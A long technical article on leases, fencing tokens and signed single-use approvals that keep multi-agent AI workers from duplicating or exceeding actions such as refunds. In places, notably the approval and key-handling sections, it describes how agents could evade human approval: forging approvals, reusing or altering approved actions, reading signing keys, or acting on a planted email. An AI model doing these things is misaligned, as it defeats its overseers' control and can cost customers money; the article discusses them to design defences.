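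A worker that is waiting for approval can go silent without having failed. Worker A, for example, has nothing to do if a staff member takes an hour to approve the $500 refund. Gosmar and colleagues' test for stalled work exempts tasks that are waiting for approval, outside input or another agent's result. For the shop, the simplest solution is to give the task a "waiting for approval" status that needs no lease. Any free worker can claim the task once the answer arrives.

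### Limits on the total time

A lease that a worker can renew forever doesn't limit how long the worker takes. Lin notes that Cursor's agents occasionally ran for far too long, even in the design that worked. Most systems therefore add a cap that no heartbeat can extend. In the proposal by Gosmar and colleagues, an agent can declare a maximum duration when it starts a task, and the server may mark the task as timed out after that. Yang and colleagues set layered limits for each training attempt: 5,400 seconds for the remote environment, 3,600 for the agent and 900 for the program that checks its work.

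Marcus caps renewals at ten and flags a task as possibly stuck after five. It also shortens each renewed lease by 10% to discourage agents from holding tasks they never finish. The reduction has little effect, because leases never fall below 60 seconds and a 90-second lease reaches that floor at the fourth renewal. The documentation ties the renewal count to progress reports and separately describes how ordinary tool calls extend a lease. An agent that keeps calling tools without reporting progress may therefore never reach the cap.

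OpenAI's Symphony has several time and turn limits, but no firm limit on the total time an agent can spend on an issue. Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026) reproduce the specification in *En open source-spec för Codex-orkestrering*, the Swedish version of their post. Symphony has a five-minute stall timeout and checks every 30 seconds, so it kills a silent agent 300 to 330 seconds after the agent's last message, or after the start if the agent has sent none. It first retries after 10 seconds, and the delay doubles with each further failure, up to five minutes. A turn, in which Codex works until it reports back, can last up to an hour, and a session can have up to 20 turns. But if the issue is still open when a session ends normally, Symphony checks again after about a second and can start another session. An agent that keeps producing messages without finishing could occupy one of the ten places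 for agents until somebody closes the issue.

Symphony has an advantage over a plain lease because it starts the agent's process itself and can kill it before reassigning the task. An orchestrator that only hands out leases to workers on other machines has to rely on them to stop.

A cap on an agent's working time probably cuts off difficult tasks more often than easy ones. Yang and colleagues found a similar bias in training, where they start more attempts than they need, keep the ones that finish first and cancel the rest to avoid waiting for slow ones. In one step, they canceled 48 of 561 attempts, and they found that the canceled attempts came disproportionately from the hardest kinds of task. If the shop's orchestrator hands a difficult refund to the next worker with the same cap, that worker is likely to run out of time too, so the task should go to a person after two or three expirations.

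### Leases on single actions and shared resources

A lease can also cover a single change to a device instead of a whole task. *HearthNet* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) runs several agents in a smart home, where an old command can turn the lights off on someone hours after the reason for it has passed. For each change to a device, an agent needs a short-lived lease from the root agent, which coordinates the others. The lease specifies the agent, the device, the permitted operation and its range, for example a brightness below 60%. It also records the expiration time and the versions of the home's state and policy on which the root agent based its decision. The software that controls the device rejects a command if the lease is missing, has expired or does not cover the command, or if the recorded state is out of date.

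In live tests, the system rejected all five commands with expired or invalid leases and all five based on old state, and it rejected no valid commands. Checking a lease took less than 0.01 milliseconds in at least 95% of cases. Five attempts of each kind are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the check only compares recorded values, so the test mainly shows that Zhan and colleagues connected it properly. Their test home had four agents and about ten devices, and they did not test agents under an attacker's control. Ordinary code enforces each lease, but the root agent that grants them is a language model and can grant a bad one.

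HearthNet also uses heartbeats to detect dead agents. When an agent misses two in a row, the root agent marks it as unresponsive and may give its unfinished commands to another agent, but only with new leases based on the current state. These leases are closer to approvals than to work leases, since each one permits a particular change instead of reserving a job.

Agents working on different tasks on a shared computer can also interfere with each other. For example, an agent that needs a network port may shut down a healthy program already using it. *LeaseGuard* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the existing user of a port, file, lock or share of memory a renewable lease on it. Before an agent acts, a program checks who holds the resource, whether the holder is healthy and whether the action would harm it. The program can then allow the action, limit it, suggest an alternative or make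 the agent wait. A task can displace a healthy one only with a separate, single-use authorization.

Zhu and colleagues wrote 60 conflicts and ran each with two small models, for 120 runs per method. "Both succeeded" in the table means that the new task finished and the existing one survived.

| Method | Healthy task destroyed | New task finished | Both succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 105 of 120 | 118 of 120 | 13 of 120 |
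| Prompt asking the model to protect existing work | 88 of 120 | 114 of 120 | 26 of 120 |
| Lock on each resource | 105 of 120 | 118 of 120 | 13 of 120 |
| Ban on destructive operations | 0 of 120 | 13 of 120 | 13 of 120 |
| LeaseGuard | 0 of 120 | 110 of 120 | 110 of 120 |

The lock made no difference because it put the agents' requests in order but didn't track who was using the resource, so a destructive request went through as soon as its turn came. The ban protected existing work mostly by stopping the new task from finishing. Zhu and colleagues' program kept both tasks going mainly by suggesting alternatives, such as another port, and 73 of the 81 attempts to use an alternative succeeded. Its decisions took less than a tenth of a millisecond on average, although asking the model to choose an alternative added one to three seconds.

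The models had 0.6 and 2 billion parameters and picked their actions from a fixed list, so the weak result for the prompt is weak evidence about the best current models. The comparison between a lock and a lease depends much less on the model. Agents in these tests could act only through the program, but an agent with direct access to the operating system could bypass it.

Two of the tests exposed weaknesses. The first version of LeaseGuard recognized a lease's owner by its task identifier alone, so an agent that copied the identifier could destroy the owner's work. The next version also checked who was using the identifier, which blocked the attack. In both versions, a healthy program that missed its renewal lost its protection, and another agent could then shut it down. Zhu and colleagues suggest reliable renewals, or a check on the holder's health before its lease ends. The same check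 would help with work leases. Before reclaiming a task, the orchestrator could check whether the worker's process still exists on its machine.

### When the lease service fails

The code that manages leases can also fail. Marcus' documentation describes a fault in which the monitor attaches to a part of the server that no longer exists by the time requests arrive, so the monitor never runs and tasks stay assigned to dead agents indefinitely. A second fault leaves a reclaimed task in the server's own list of assigned work, so no agent can pick it up. Neither fault produces an error, so an operator who watches only for errors will miss both. An alert on the oldest expired lease still in place would catch the monitor failure.

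When an orchestrator comes back after an outage, all the leases have expired, and its first scan could take tasks from every healthy worker at once. The simplest remedy is to give each leased task a new 120-second lease before that scan. Workers that are still alive will renew in time, and the tasks of dead workers will become available again two minutes later than usual.

Metere avoids the mass removal by using one clock to pause processes and another to remove them. Several coordinators grant leases by majority agreement, and about once a second they sign a new block, an entry in a shared record. Each process measures its lease on its own clock and pauses when the lease runs out. It is permanently removed only after a set number of blocks since its last renewal, which was 12 in one of the tests. If too many coordinators fail, they can't sign new blocks and the count stops. All work still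 pauses as the leases run out, but no process is removed because of the coordinators' failure.

In the tests, four coordinators supervised a physics simulation of 16 processes, with six-second leases and a heartbeat every second. When Metere killed one coordinator, the other three carried on and no process paused. When Metere killed two, all 16 processes paused 3.23 seconds later. They resumed 1.32 seconds after the coordinators came back, and the simulation finished normally. Supervision did not measurably slow the calculation, but it added about three seconds to the start of each job. Everything ran on one computer, so the tests don't show how the system performs on a real network. Pausing also wastes time that a system without such strict rules would have spent working.

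A pause has to reach everything the worker has started. In an early version of Metere's system, the signal stopped the agent but not the simulation it had launched, so the supervisor now stops all of the agent's descendant processes. Metere repeated the coordinator test with 16 agents and ten-second leases. All the agents paused within eight seconds, and none sent a new request to the model during the ten seconds when all were paused. One request sent before the pause still went through.

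## What happens after a lease expires

When a lease expires, a record changes in the orchestrator's database, but the old worker keeps running. Suppose Worker A holds the refund with token 7, and only its tool calls extend the lease, as in Marcus. Two minutes into a four-minute model call, the lease expires and the orchestrator gives the task to Worker B with token 8. When the model's reply arrives, it contains a tool call to refund $500, and Worker A's program sends it.

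*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) uses a similar case to argue that a lease is not authority to write. In that case, the old worker is running normally but never received a message saying it had lost the task.

If Worker A's program checked its lease right before sending anything, it would catch the refund from the four-minute model call, but the lease could still expire before a request took effect. Kleppmann (2016) describes two ways this can happen in an analysis of Redlock, a locking method for the Redis database. First, the process can pause between the check and the write. Some language runtimes, for example, pause a program to reclaim memory, and these pauses have occasionally lasted several minutes. Second, the network can delay a request after the program has sent it. In one incident at GitHub, packets arrived about 90 seconds late.

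### Refusing the old worker's request

In Kleppmann's solution, the component that makes the change checks the fencing token that the worker sends with every write. In his example, client 1 gets token 33 and pauses until its lease expires. Client 2 gets token 34 and writes to a storage server. When client 1 resumes and tries to write with token 33, the server rejects the write because it has already processed one with token 34. The source code of etcd, a database that programs use for coordination, includes a small demonstration of this sequence that developers can run.

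In both examples the new holder writes first, but the old worker's request can also arrive before the new holder has sent anything. Burrows (2006) describes Google's lock service in *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* and gives two ways to check a token. A server can compare the token with the current state of the lock or with the most recent token the server has seen. The table shows the result of each check when Worker A's refund arrives first.

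| Event | Gateway compares with the highest token seen | Gateway compares with the token on record |
|---|---|---|
| B claims the task with token 8 | Highest seen is still 6 | Token on record is 8 |
| A submits the refund with token 7 | 7 is higher than 6, so it pays $500 | 7 is not 8, so it refuses |
| B submits the refund with token 8 | 8 is higher than 7, so it pays another $500 | 8 matches, so it pays $500 |

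If the gateway rejects only tokens lower than the highest it has seen, it can still accept a late request from Worker A with token 7, because it first receives token 8 with Worker B's first request. This may do little harm if both workers write the same file, since Worker B's version replaces Worker A's, but if both send a payment, both payments go through. The gateway should also check the lease's expiration time, because token 7 stays on record after the lease expires, until another worker claims the task.

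The check against the record still leaves a small gap, because the gateway could read token 7 and approve Worker A's refund just before Worker B claims the task. If leases and refunds are in the same database, the gateway can close it by checking the token and recording the refund as "sending" in one transaction. Then either Worker B's claim comes first and the gateway refuses Worker A, or the transaction comes first and Worker B finds the refund on record.

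If they are in separate databases, the orchestrator can register token 8 with the gateway before it hands over the task. The highest token the gateway has seen is then the current one. Andreakis (2026), in *Machine-Checked Dual-Write Recovery from a Commit Log*, proved that a rule of this kind prevents duplicates under stated conditions. Under that rule, a worker that takes over raises the lowest token the target will accept and, in the same step, reads the target's record of what it has already accepted.

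Andreakis also proved what can go wrong without such a rule when a lost heartbeat leaves two workers recovering the same task. Each worker decides once whether to send the missing payment. If both decide to send it, the customer may get it twice. If neither does, the customer gets nothing. If only one does, that worker may crash before sending it.

A current token only shows that the request comes from the right worker. As Jarmak points out, the new worker's request still has to pass all the usual checks, so a $5,000 refund should fail even with token 8.

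Salvatore Sanfilippo, who designed Redlock, replied to Kleppmann under the name antirez (2016). He argues that people mostly need locks for things that can't check a token, such as another company's interface or a physical object, and that a target able to reject stale writes hardly needs a strong lock. He adds that a unique random token would also work if the target stores the current token and compares incoming tokens with it.

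The first objection applies to the shop, because its payment company will not check the shop's tokens. The shop can check them at the gateway, but not after a request has left it. Sanfilippo is also right that random tokens work when the gateway compares a token with the record, because it only tests whether the two values are equal. The highest-seen check, however, needs numbers that rise. Some physical equipment can also take part in these checks. *LAP* (2026), a protocol for agents that operate laboratory instruments, raises a number with every lease and rejects a task sent under a lapsed lease once the instrument has a new holder.

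### Clocks and stopping early

A worker that times its lease on its own clock and stops early, like the processes in Metere's system, sends the gateway fewer late requests to refuse. Gray and Cheriton worked out which clock errors are dangerous. If the orchestrator's clock runs fast or Worker A's runs slow, the orchestrator may reassign the task before the lease has expired on Worker A's clock. The opposite errors only make Worker A stop sooner than necessary.

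The two clocks don't have to show the same time of day, as long as their speeds differ by a known amount at most. The orchestrator can then send the length of the lease instead of the time at which it ends. Suppose each clock may run fast or slow by a fraction ρ, and the lease lasts L seconds. In the worst case, the orchestrator's clock is fast and the worker's is slow, so the worker has to stop when its own clock has counted

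L × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

seconds since it sent its last successful heartbeat. For a 120-second lease and an error of 1%, that is 117.6 seconds. With an error of 10%, the figure Sanfilippo uses as an example, it is 98.2 seconds.

This calculation assumes that clocks drift but don't jump. System time can jump when an administrator or a time service corrects it, and Kleppmann pointed out that Redis used system time to expire locks. Sanfilippo agreed that Redis should switch to a monotonic clock, which counts steadily forward regardless of those corrections. On Linux, the standard monotonic clock stops while the computer is asleep, so a worker on a laptop needs the variant that keeps counting.

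Worker A also has to leave enough time for the action to finish. If a payment call can take 30 seconds, the worker shouldn't start one with 10 seconds left on its lease. It can renew the lease first and start with a full term.

A program can pause when its lease expires without abandoning its work. In Chubby, the client-side software keeps a cautious estimate of when its lease ends. Once that time passes, it blocks further calls, warns the application and waits up to 45 seconds by default for contact to return. An agent's program could similarly hold back tool calls and keep the conversation in case a renewal still succeeds.

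Strict time limits also waste good work. *Token Coherence* (2026) reports that a system in which agents edit shared documents reverted valid edits because the time ran out before the model had finished writing. The paper gives no formula linking the model's speed to the risk of losing an edit, so a team would have to measure how long its own model calls take, including the slowest ones.

### Requests that have already left

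No token can recall a refund that the gateway has already forwarded. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows how a payment already sent can break a spending limit. Two workers share a budget of two payments, one each. Worker B makes its payment, and Worker A sends its own, but the reply to Worker A gets lost. The controller declares Worker A dead and returns its payment to the budget as unused, and Worker B uses it to make a second payment. Worker A's payment then goes through, which makes three payments on a budget of two.

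Under Zhu and Wang's rule, the budget for Worker A's payment stays blocked until the controller has trustworthy evidence that the payment succeeded or that it never will. If no evidence arrives, the controller can write the amount off but can never spend it again. The rule kept the budget intact in tests with crashes, repeated messages and late payments, although the tests used simulated components rather than live agents.

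Andreakis proved that after a crash, no rule that reads only the shop's own records can guarantee that a refund is paid exactly once, because those records look the same whether or not the payment service accepted the refund.

The payment service's list of accepted refunds shows whether it accepted the earlier refund, unless the old request is still on its way. In that case, the payment service would also have to reject requests from earlier workers. It doesn't check the shop's tokens, so the shop has to use an idempotency key or wait.

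Chubby has an imperfect fallback for servers that can't check tokens. If a lock's holder fails, Chubby can stop anyone else from acquiring the lock for up to a minute, so that delayed requests have time to arrive. That is long enough for ordinary delays, but it would have been too short for the 90-second delay at GitHub. The shop could likewise wait a few minutes before it reassigns a refund. Customers rarely need refunds within minutes, so the wait would do little harm.

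Rejecting old requests can also delay work. In one of Andreakis's cases, the rejected request was the only one that would have completed a later piece of work, and that work stayed undone until somebody sent it again.

### What the next worker inherits

Marcus has a fairly complete procedure for reassigning a coding task. Each agent works on its own Git branch, a separate line of changes. When Marcus takes a task back, it writes a note with the old agent's name and branch, its reported progress, the time it spent and the reason for the handover. The new agent receives this note with its instructions, which include the command to merge the old branch into its own. The merge carries over the old agent's commits but not its uncommitted edits.

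The handover note expires after 24 hours. Marcus keeps the working copy only in memory and posts another copy as a comment on the task board. If a bug drops the working copy when the server reloads the project, the next agent won't see the note in its instructions.

The note has no field for changes to outside systems. That is reasonable for code, since the work itself is on the branch. For a refund, Worker B can't tell from "80% complete" whether the customer has the money. It can reuse the order details and the draft reply, but it needs a separate record of side effects, and the gateway is the natural place to keep one.

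Worker B has to claim the task before it reads that record, because otherwise Worker A can still pay between the reading and the claim. After the claim, the gateway refuses new requests from Worker A, so only requests that the gateway has already forwarded can change the record.

| Gateway's record for order 1182 | Worker B's next step |
|---|---|
| No refund forwarded | Propose the refund under token 8 |
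| Refund forwarded and confirmed | Mark the task as done |
| Refund forwarded, no reply | Send no new refund; query the payment service, and ask a person if the result stays unclear |
| Payment service rejected the refund | Read the reason before proposing anything else |

The gateway must write its entry before it forwards the refund. Otherwise a crash after forwarding could leave a payment with no record. Jarmak recommends storing the intended action under a fixed identifier, so that a replacement can reuse it if it has to retry. The outside system must then return the earlier result, reach the same final state, or force someone to reconcile the two attempts.

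The model should not write this retry from scratch. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, describes a hazard raised by work on a system called ACR-Fence. An agent restarted from a saved state tends to produce slightly different requests. Worker A might give the reason for the refund as "damaged item" and Worker B as "item arrived broken", and the target service would treat them as two requests. The survey's remedy is to record completed effects and replay their results instead of resending the requests.

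### Leases during an approval wait

A staff member may take an hour to approve the refund, but the lease lasts two minutes. If the lease were long enough to cover the wait, the orchestrator would need over an hour to detect a crash. Worker A could instead keep renewing the lease while it waits, but this would occupy a worker that has nothing to do, and a restart during the hour would still lose the task.

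The "waiting for approval" status, which needs no lease, avoids both problems. To park the task there, Worker A's program saves the proposed refund and the conversation so far, then gives up the lease. The orchestrator needs two more operations:

```
park(task, worker, token, request)
    if worker and token match the task, and now < task.expires:
        task.request = request
        task.status  = "waiting"
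        task.owner   = none
    otherwise refuse

answer(task, decision)
    if task.status = "waiting":
        task.decision = decision
        task.status   = "ready"
    otherwise refuse
```

If Worker A parked the task under token 7, the worker that claims it after the staff member answers gets token 8, even if that is Worker A again. The approval therefore has to name the refund rather than the token, because an approval tied to token 7 would be useless by the time a worker acted on it. If the staff member clicks "approve" twice, the second click has no effect because the task is no longer waiting.

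The worker that resumes the task pays the refund, so it needs a lease at least as much as the worker that proposed the refund. Netresearch, a software company, overlooked this in nr-llm, its AI extension for the TYPO3 content management system. The company's published design records describe how the problem arose and how the company fixed it.

Netresearch's *ADR-104* (July 2026) introduced heartbeats for agents that take jobs from a queue. A worker renews its lease after every step. If the database no longer lists the worker as the job's owner, the worker stops without changing the job's status. A cleanup program puts an abandoned job back in the queue up to three times. Jobs that a person started directly or that resumed after an approval had no lease.

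Two days later, Netresearch's *ADR-112* (2026) added protection against repeated writes. Before a tool changes anything, the program marks the job as mid-write and renews the lease. If the worker disappears while the job is marked, and repeating the write would be unsafe, the cleanup program fails the job instead of retrying it. Unlike fencing, this doesn't stop the old worker from finishing its write late, though no second worker will repeat it.

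The program could set this mark only on a job with an owner. Netresearch's *ADR-141* (August 2026) found that four of the five routes from a job to a tool had no lease, and that nothing in the released software used the fifth, the queue. Tools that write needed a person's approval, so they ran after the job resumed, and the code for resuming a job deliberately erased its owner and lease. The released tools that write therefore ran without the protection, although every part of it existed.

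Netresearch decided against sending all jobs through the queue, partly because a resumed job would still have bypassed the queue. Instead, every part of a job that can run a tool now claims a lease, including the part after an approval. The program rejects any write without a lease, so a developer who adds a route and forgets the lease will get an error instead of an unprotected write. The records contain no report of a duplicate write caused by the gap.

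The new design still can't guarantee that a write happens exactly once. If a write succeeds but the program crashes before it removes the mark, the job looks the same as one that a crash interrupted halfway. Netresearch retries neither job, so a person has to find out what happened.

A pause for human attention can also last indefinitely. GenBrain AI's *How a 15-Minute Timeout Made Our Agent Fleet Permanently Idle* describes a program that prompts idle agents to check for new work. To avoid interrupting conversations, it sent no prompts for 15 minutes after anyone used an agent's terminal. The agents finished their first tasks and then sat idle. Because nothing was happening, the founder kept looking at the terminals about every ten minutes, and each look restarted the 15 minutes. Every health check passed the whole time.

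The same rule also blocked urgent messages about newly assigned work. A misnamed password setting contributed to the problem by stopping many messages between agents from arriving. GenBrain AI cut the pause to two minutes and let assigned work bypass it. In the shop, a staff member's decision should make the task available immediately. If nobody decides within a day, the orchestrator should alert someone, and viewing the task should not restart the one-day limit.

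## Signed approvals that work once

The `answer` operation stores the staff member's decision as a plain value next to the task. Any program that can write to that record can approve a refund, and nothing connects the word "approved" to the $500 refund on order 1182. A signed approval solves both problems because only the staff member can produce it and it contains a fingerprint of the exact refund.

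European banks already follow a similar rule. As Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) point out in *Approve What, Exactly?*, the code a customer enters for an online payment must be linked to the amount and the payee, and changing either makes the code invalid. Their gateway, Agent Step-Up (ASU), applies this rule to agents' tool calls, and they tested it against several other designs.

### Freezing the refund

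When Worker A proposes the refund, the gateway saves its own copy, which Worker A can't edit:

```
{"amount_cents":50000,"currency":"USD","destination":"original card","operation":"refund","order":"1182"}
```

The gateway then computes a digest of this text with SHA-256, a standard function that turns a text of any length into 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same digest.

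The staff member has to see the saved refund itself, not just Worker A's description of it, so code in the gateway should fill in the approval screen from the saved text. Kodathala and colleagues showed the risk in a test of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. In one MCP mode, the server that provides a tool also writes the question the user sees. When the researchers requested a payment of 10 to one account and 10,000 to another, the two questions were identical, and both payments ran after the test program accepted them. The MCP specification already tells developers to use a different mode for sensitive requests.

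If the staff member agrees, their phone signs a record like this:

```
digest      SHA-256 of the saved text
approver    staff-07
recipient   live refund gateway
issued      14:05:00
expires     14:20:00
nonce       32 random hexadecimal characters
signature   covers the six fields above
```

The approval's recipient is the gateway that may act on it, not the customer who gets the money. The 15 minutes start when the staff member signs, so the hour before that doesn't count. If no worker claims the task in time, the approval lapses and the staff member has to sign again.

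The worker that resumes the task sends the approval to the gateway, which runs these checks after checking the lease:

```
redeem(approval)
    refuse unless the signature matches the approver's key
    refuse unless this approver may approve this refund
    refuse unless approval.recipient = this gateway
    refuse unless approval.digest = digest of the saved text
    refuse unless approval.expires - approval.issued <= 15 min
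    refuse unless now < approval.expires
    refuse unless the nonce is unused, and mark it as used
    send the saved refund
```

The last line sends the gateway's own copy, as ASU does. An agent may submit its arguments again when it retries a call, but ASU rejects the call if their digest has changed and otherwise runs the call with the arguments it stored.

### Two texts for one request

A digest depends on the exact bytes of a text, and programs can write the same request in different ways:

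```
{"order": "1182", "amount": 500}
{"amount":500.0,"order":"1182"}
```

Both lines encode the same request, a refund of 500 on order 1182, but they have different digests. If the approval screen used one version and the gateway the other, the gateway would refuse a valid approval. A canonical form prevents this by allowing only one way to write each request. RFC 8785 is a published specification that defines such a form for JSON, the data format used here. It sorts the field names, removes optional spaces and fixes how to write each number. Both lines then become `{"amount":500,"order":"1182"}`.

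Number formatting can cause errors even in careful designs. ADR 0030, the approval design in Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit, formats decimal numbers as Python does, which can differ from RFC 8785. For example, Python writes 500.0 where RFC 8785 requires 500. Kodathala and colleagues found that three of five sample numbers would get a different digest in a checker written in another language. This error blocks valid approvals but doesn't let altered ones through. The shop can avoid it by storing amounts as whole cents.

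The opposite error, giving two different actions the same digest, is dangerous. Suppose a gateway joined the order number and the amount with nothing between them before computing the digest. A $500 refund on order 1182 and a $2,500 refund on order 118 would both become "1182500", so an approval for either would also authorize the other. Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026) warn in *SUDP* that an ambiguous encoding can defeat an approval in this way however strong the digest function is. Including field names and quotation marks gives the two refunds different encodings.

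ASU also standardizes a few kinds of value before it computes the digest, such as by converting email addresses to lower case. Standardizing can't make "damaged item" match "item arrived broken", but the gateway avoids that problem by sending its saved copy.

### What each field prevents

The table shows what could go wrong if the shop left out one part of the approval and the check that uses it.

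| Missing part | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Digest | The staff member approves $500 on order 1182, and the approval releases $5,000 or a refund on order 1183 |
| Approver | The gateway can't check whether this person may approve refunds of this size |
| Recipient | A second gateway with its own list of used nonces accepts the same approval |
| Issue time | The gateway can't enforce a maximum lifetime, so an approval dated to expire next year stays valid until then |
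| Expiry | Someone finds an unused approval from last month and pays the refund after the shop has settled the complaint another way |
| Nonce | Worker A sends the same approval three times, and the customer gets $1,500 |
| Signature | Worker A writes "approved by staff-07" and pays itself out of the queue |

A list of used digests could not replace the nonce. If the shop later owed the customer another $500 on the same order, the second refund would have the same digest and the gateway would refuse it. Adding a unique number to each proposal would fix that, but that number would itself be a nonce.

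Kodathala and colleagues tested some of these omissions. In simulated attacks on an approval that covered a whole run or session, changing the action after approval and reusing the approval both worked every time. Neither attack worked against ASU. They also analyzed the designs with Tamarin, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. When they removed only the step that uses up an approval, Tamarin showed that an action could run twice on one approval, while the other main properties still held. These results are as expected, since each check exists to stop one of these attacks. They mainly show that the checks don't depend on each other in some hidden way and that the ASU code carries them out.

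### Who holds the key

In shared-key authentication, the approver's software and the gateway hold the same secret. The software computes a short code from the secret and the record, and the gateway repeats the calculation and compares the results. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an earlier gateway by Kodathala, uses HMAC, the standard method, to authenticate each message a user sends to an agent. HMAC is fast and simple, but anyone who can check a code can also make one. If the staff member later denied approving a refund, an auditor couldn't tell whether the staff member or the gateway had produced the code.

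In a public-key signature, the staff member's phone keeps a private key that makes signatures, and the gateway holds a related public key that can only check them. ASU uses passkeys, which many people already have on their phones for logging in to websites without a password. An auditor with the public key can check an approval years later without having to trust the gateway. When Kodathala and colleagues replaced the passkey with a shared key in their model, they lost only this independent proof. The agent still couldn't forge an approval, because it didn't have the shared key.

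A shared key may be enough for a small shop, because its gateway already holds the payment credentials and an attacker who controlled it could pay refunds without any approval. Public keys are more useful when another company or a court may need to rely on the record. They also help when several gateways check approvals, because each extra copy of a shared key gives someone another place to steal it from.

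With either method, the agent must not be able to reach the signing key. An agent with access to a command line can often read the files and settings on its machine. If the key is among them, an agent misled by a stranger's email can sign its own refund, and the signature will pass the gateway's check. An agent that can register new keys is just as dangerous, because it could register one in the name of a staff member who doesn't have one yet. ASU accepts a person's first passkey only with a one-time code sent to them outside the agent's channels.

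A valid signature shows that someone used the staff member's key on this digest. It doesn't show that the staff member read the screen, or that the screen was accurate, because a passkey signs data without displaying it. Kodathala and colleagues therefore list an accurate approval page as an assumption of their proofs. In other systems, the approval service signs with its own key and puts the staff member's name in a field. That signature shows an auditor only that the service issued the record, so the auditor has to trust the service about who clicked the button.

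### When two copies arrive together

Copies of a signed approval are identical, so the gateway can't tell from the signature whether an approval has already been used. It needs to keep a record of used approvals. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), a draft that an individual submitted to the internet standards body IETF, explicitly requires this. An auditor can check its receipts offline, but the component that carries out the action needs an online data store to prevent reuse.

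Using up a nonce has to be atomic, like claiming a task. Code that looks up the nonce and then marks it as used works only when requests arrive one at a time. Requests can overlap if Worker A's program sends the approval, gets no reply and sends it again, and two gateway processes handle the copies at the same moment.

| Step | Process 1 | Process 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the nonce: unused | |
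| 2 | | Reads the nonce: unused |
| 3 | Marks it as used | |
| 4 | | Marks it as used |
| 5 | Sends $500 | Sends $500 |

Both processes followed the rule, and the customer gets $1,000. The fix is to combine the check and the change in one conditional write:

```
UPDATE approvals
SET    status = 'used'
WHERE  nonce = ?  AND  status = 'unused'  AND  expires > now
```

The database applies the two updates to this row one after the other. The first changes one row, and the second changes none because the status is no longer "unused". The gateway sends the refund only if its update changed exactly one row. Because the same condition checks the expiry, an approval can't expire between the check and the write. A test that submits the approval twice in a row would pass with either version of the code, so the shop has to test with requests that arrive at the same time.

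The gateway has to use up the approval before it sends the refund because it could crash between the two steps. It writes its "sending" entry first for the same reason. The drawback is that a failed payment also uses up an approval. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, has the same drawback. Each of its permits covers one exact call and stays used up even if the tool fails.

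The shop can put this update in the same transaction as the lease check and the "sending" entry, so either all three succeed or none does. Santos-Grueiro's design goes further, because the target service itself uses up a single-use grant in the same step as its write. The shop can't do this with another company's payment service.

Gateways can track nonces in two ways. *aiAuthZ* stores each nonce it sees, using an operation that succeeds only if the value isn't already there, and deletes it after a set time, which must be at least as long as the signed message stays valid. SUDP, the protocol of Yu, Geng and colleagues, instead issues each nonce itself and deletes it on first use. If the store loses its data, a gateway that tracks used nonces will accept old approvals again until they expire, while one that tracks issued nonces will refuse every outstanding approval, which is inconvenient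 but safe.

### Approvals that are used up, and approvals that pause a run

*Authorization you build*, a lecture from Emmett Witchel's course at UT Austin, describes a compact approval record. In its example, an agent proposes to publish a makeup quiz. The proposed action lists the course, the quiz, the student and the opening and closing times, and includes a digest of the questions. The approval records the approver, the issue time, an expiry 15 minutes later, a nonce and a digest of the proposed action. Before the action runs, the program checks the expiry, the digest and the nonce, in that order.

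The approval record on the slides has no signature or recipient, so it is safe only if the agent can't write to where the program stores approvals. Single use depends on a function that marks the nonce as used. The slides name this function but don't show its code, so a student could write it as a lookup followed by a write, which would have the fault described above. If nobody is available to approve, the program has to stop. The code includes the comment "Never convert 'operator unavailable' into implied permission."

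ADR 0030 has the strongest test results of any outside design that Kodathala and colleagues examined. When they ran Microsoft's code, it refused actions that had changed after approval and accepted each approval only once. It also didn't accept a language model's opinion where the policy required a human decision. However, they could open 50 approval requests without hitting a limit, a problem the design leaves to the surrounding system. By their reading, the approver doesn't personally sign the action, so the approvals offer less proof to an outsider.

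OpenClaw is an open-source program for running agents that people can control through apps such as Telegram. Its *Multi-surface operator approvals* describes a new approval service. The same request may appear on a web page, on a phone and in a chat, so one person could approve it while another denies it. OpenClaw previously kept approvals in the memory of separate processes, so the first answer was sure to win only within one process. The new design stores approvals in a database and uses a conditional write like the one above, so the first answer wins and a later, conflicting answer returns the recorded decision.

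Recording the answer and using the approval are separate steps, and either can have a race condition. The design therefore includes a second conditional write, which limits an "allow once" decision to one command and keeps the record for later audits. The specified tests include submitting two answers at the same time and checking that "allow once" works exactly once. "Allow always" decisions remain valid after they are used.

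In the final design, a request that times out counts as denied. A restart also cancels every pending request, because OpenClaw keeps the full command only in memory. The shop's refund would survive a restart because it is saved. OpenClaw planned the change in five stages. Its design note lists two settings in the existing software that could still allow a request that times out. Kodathala and colleagues later read the code of an October 2026 version, without running it, and judged its single-use protection partial.

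The Agents SDK, OpenAI's library for building agents, instead pauses a run at a sensitive tool call until a person approves or rejects it, according to OpenAI's guide *Human in the loop*. In one example, the program saves the paused run to a file and loads it again after the decision. OpenAI also documents an option that keeps a tool approved for the rest of the run, so an agent with approval for one refund could send others without further approval.

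Without that option, the approval covers one exact call. When Kodathala and colleagues changed the arguments of a paused call in version 0.23.1, the library rejected it. But the approval is part of the saved run and has no separate nonce or expiry. When they restored an earlier copy of the run and resumed it, the approved call ran a second time. A program that recovers from a crash by loading an old copy could repeat a call this way by accident. Four other libraries, LangGraph, Google ADK, Agno and Pydantic AI, had the same weakness. Developers can still use the pause to collect the decision, provided the payment is made by a gateway that keeps its own record of used approvals.

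SUDP builds the approval into the protection of the password itself. A separate program, the custodian, keeps the payment credentials in encrypted form. When the agent proposes an operation o, the custodian issues a random value r that is valid for a few minutes. The user's device displays the operation and signs

β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o)),

where H is the digest function, ‖ joins the parts, and the label marks the purpose of the signature. The device also sends a key that the custodian needs to decrypt the credentials. Someone who stole only the custodian's stored data therefore couldn't make a payment.

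The custodian deletes r, checks the expiry and the other conditions, recomputes β from the operation it received, and verifies the signature. Because r stays deleted even if a later check fails, the user must sign again after a faulty submission. The Texas code instead uses up the nonce only after the other checks have passed.

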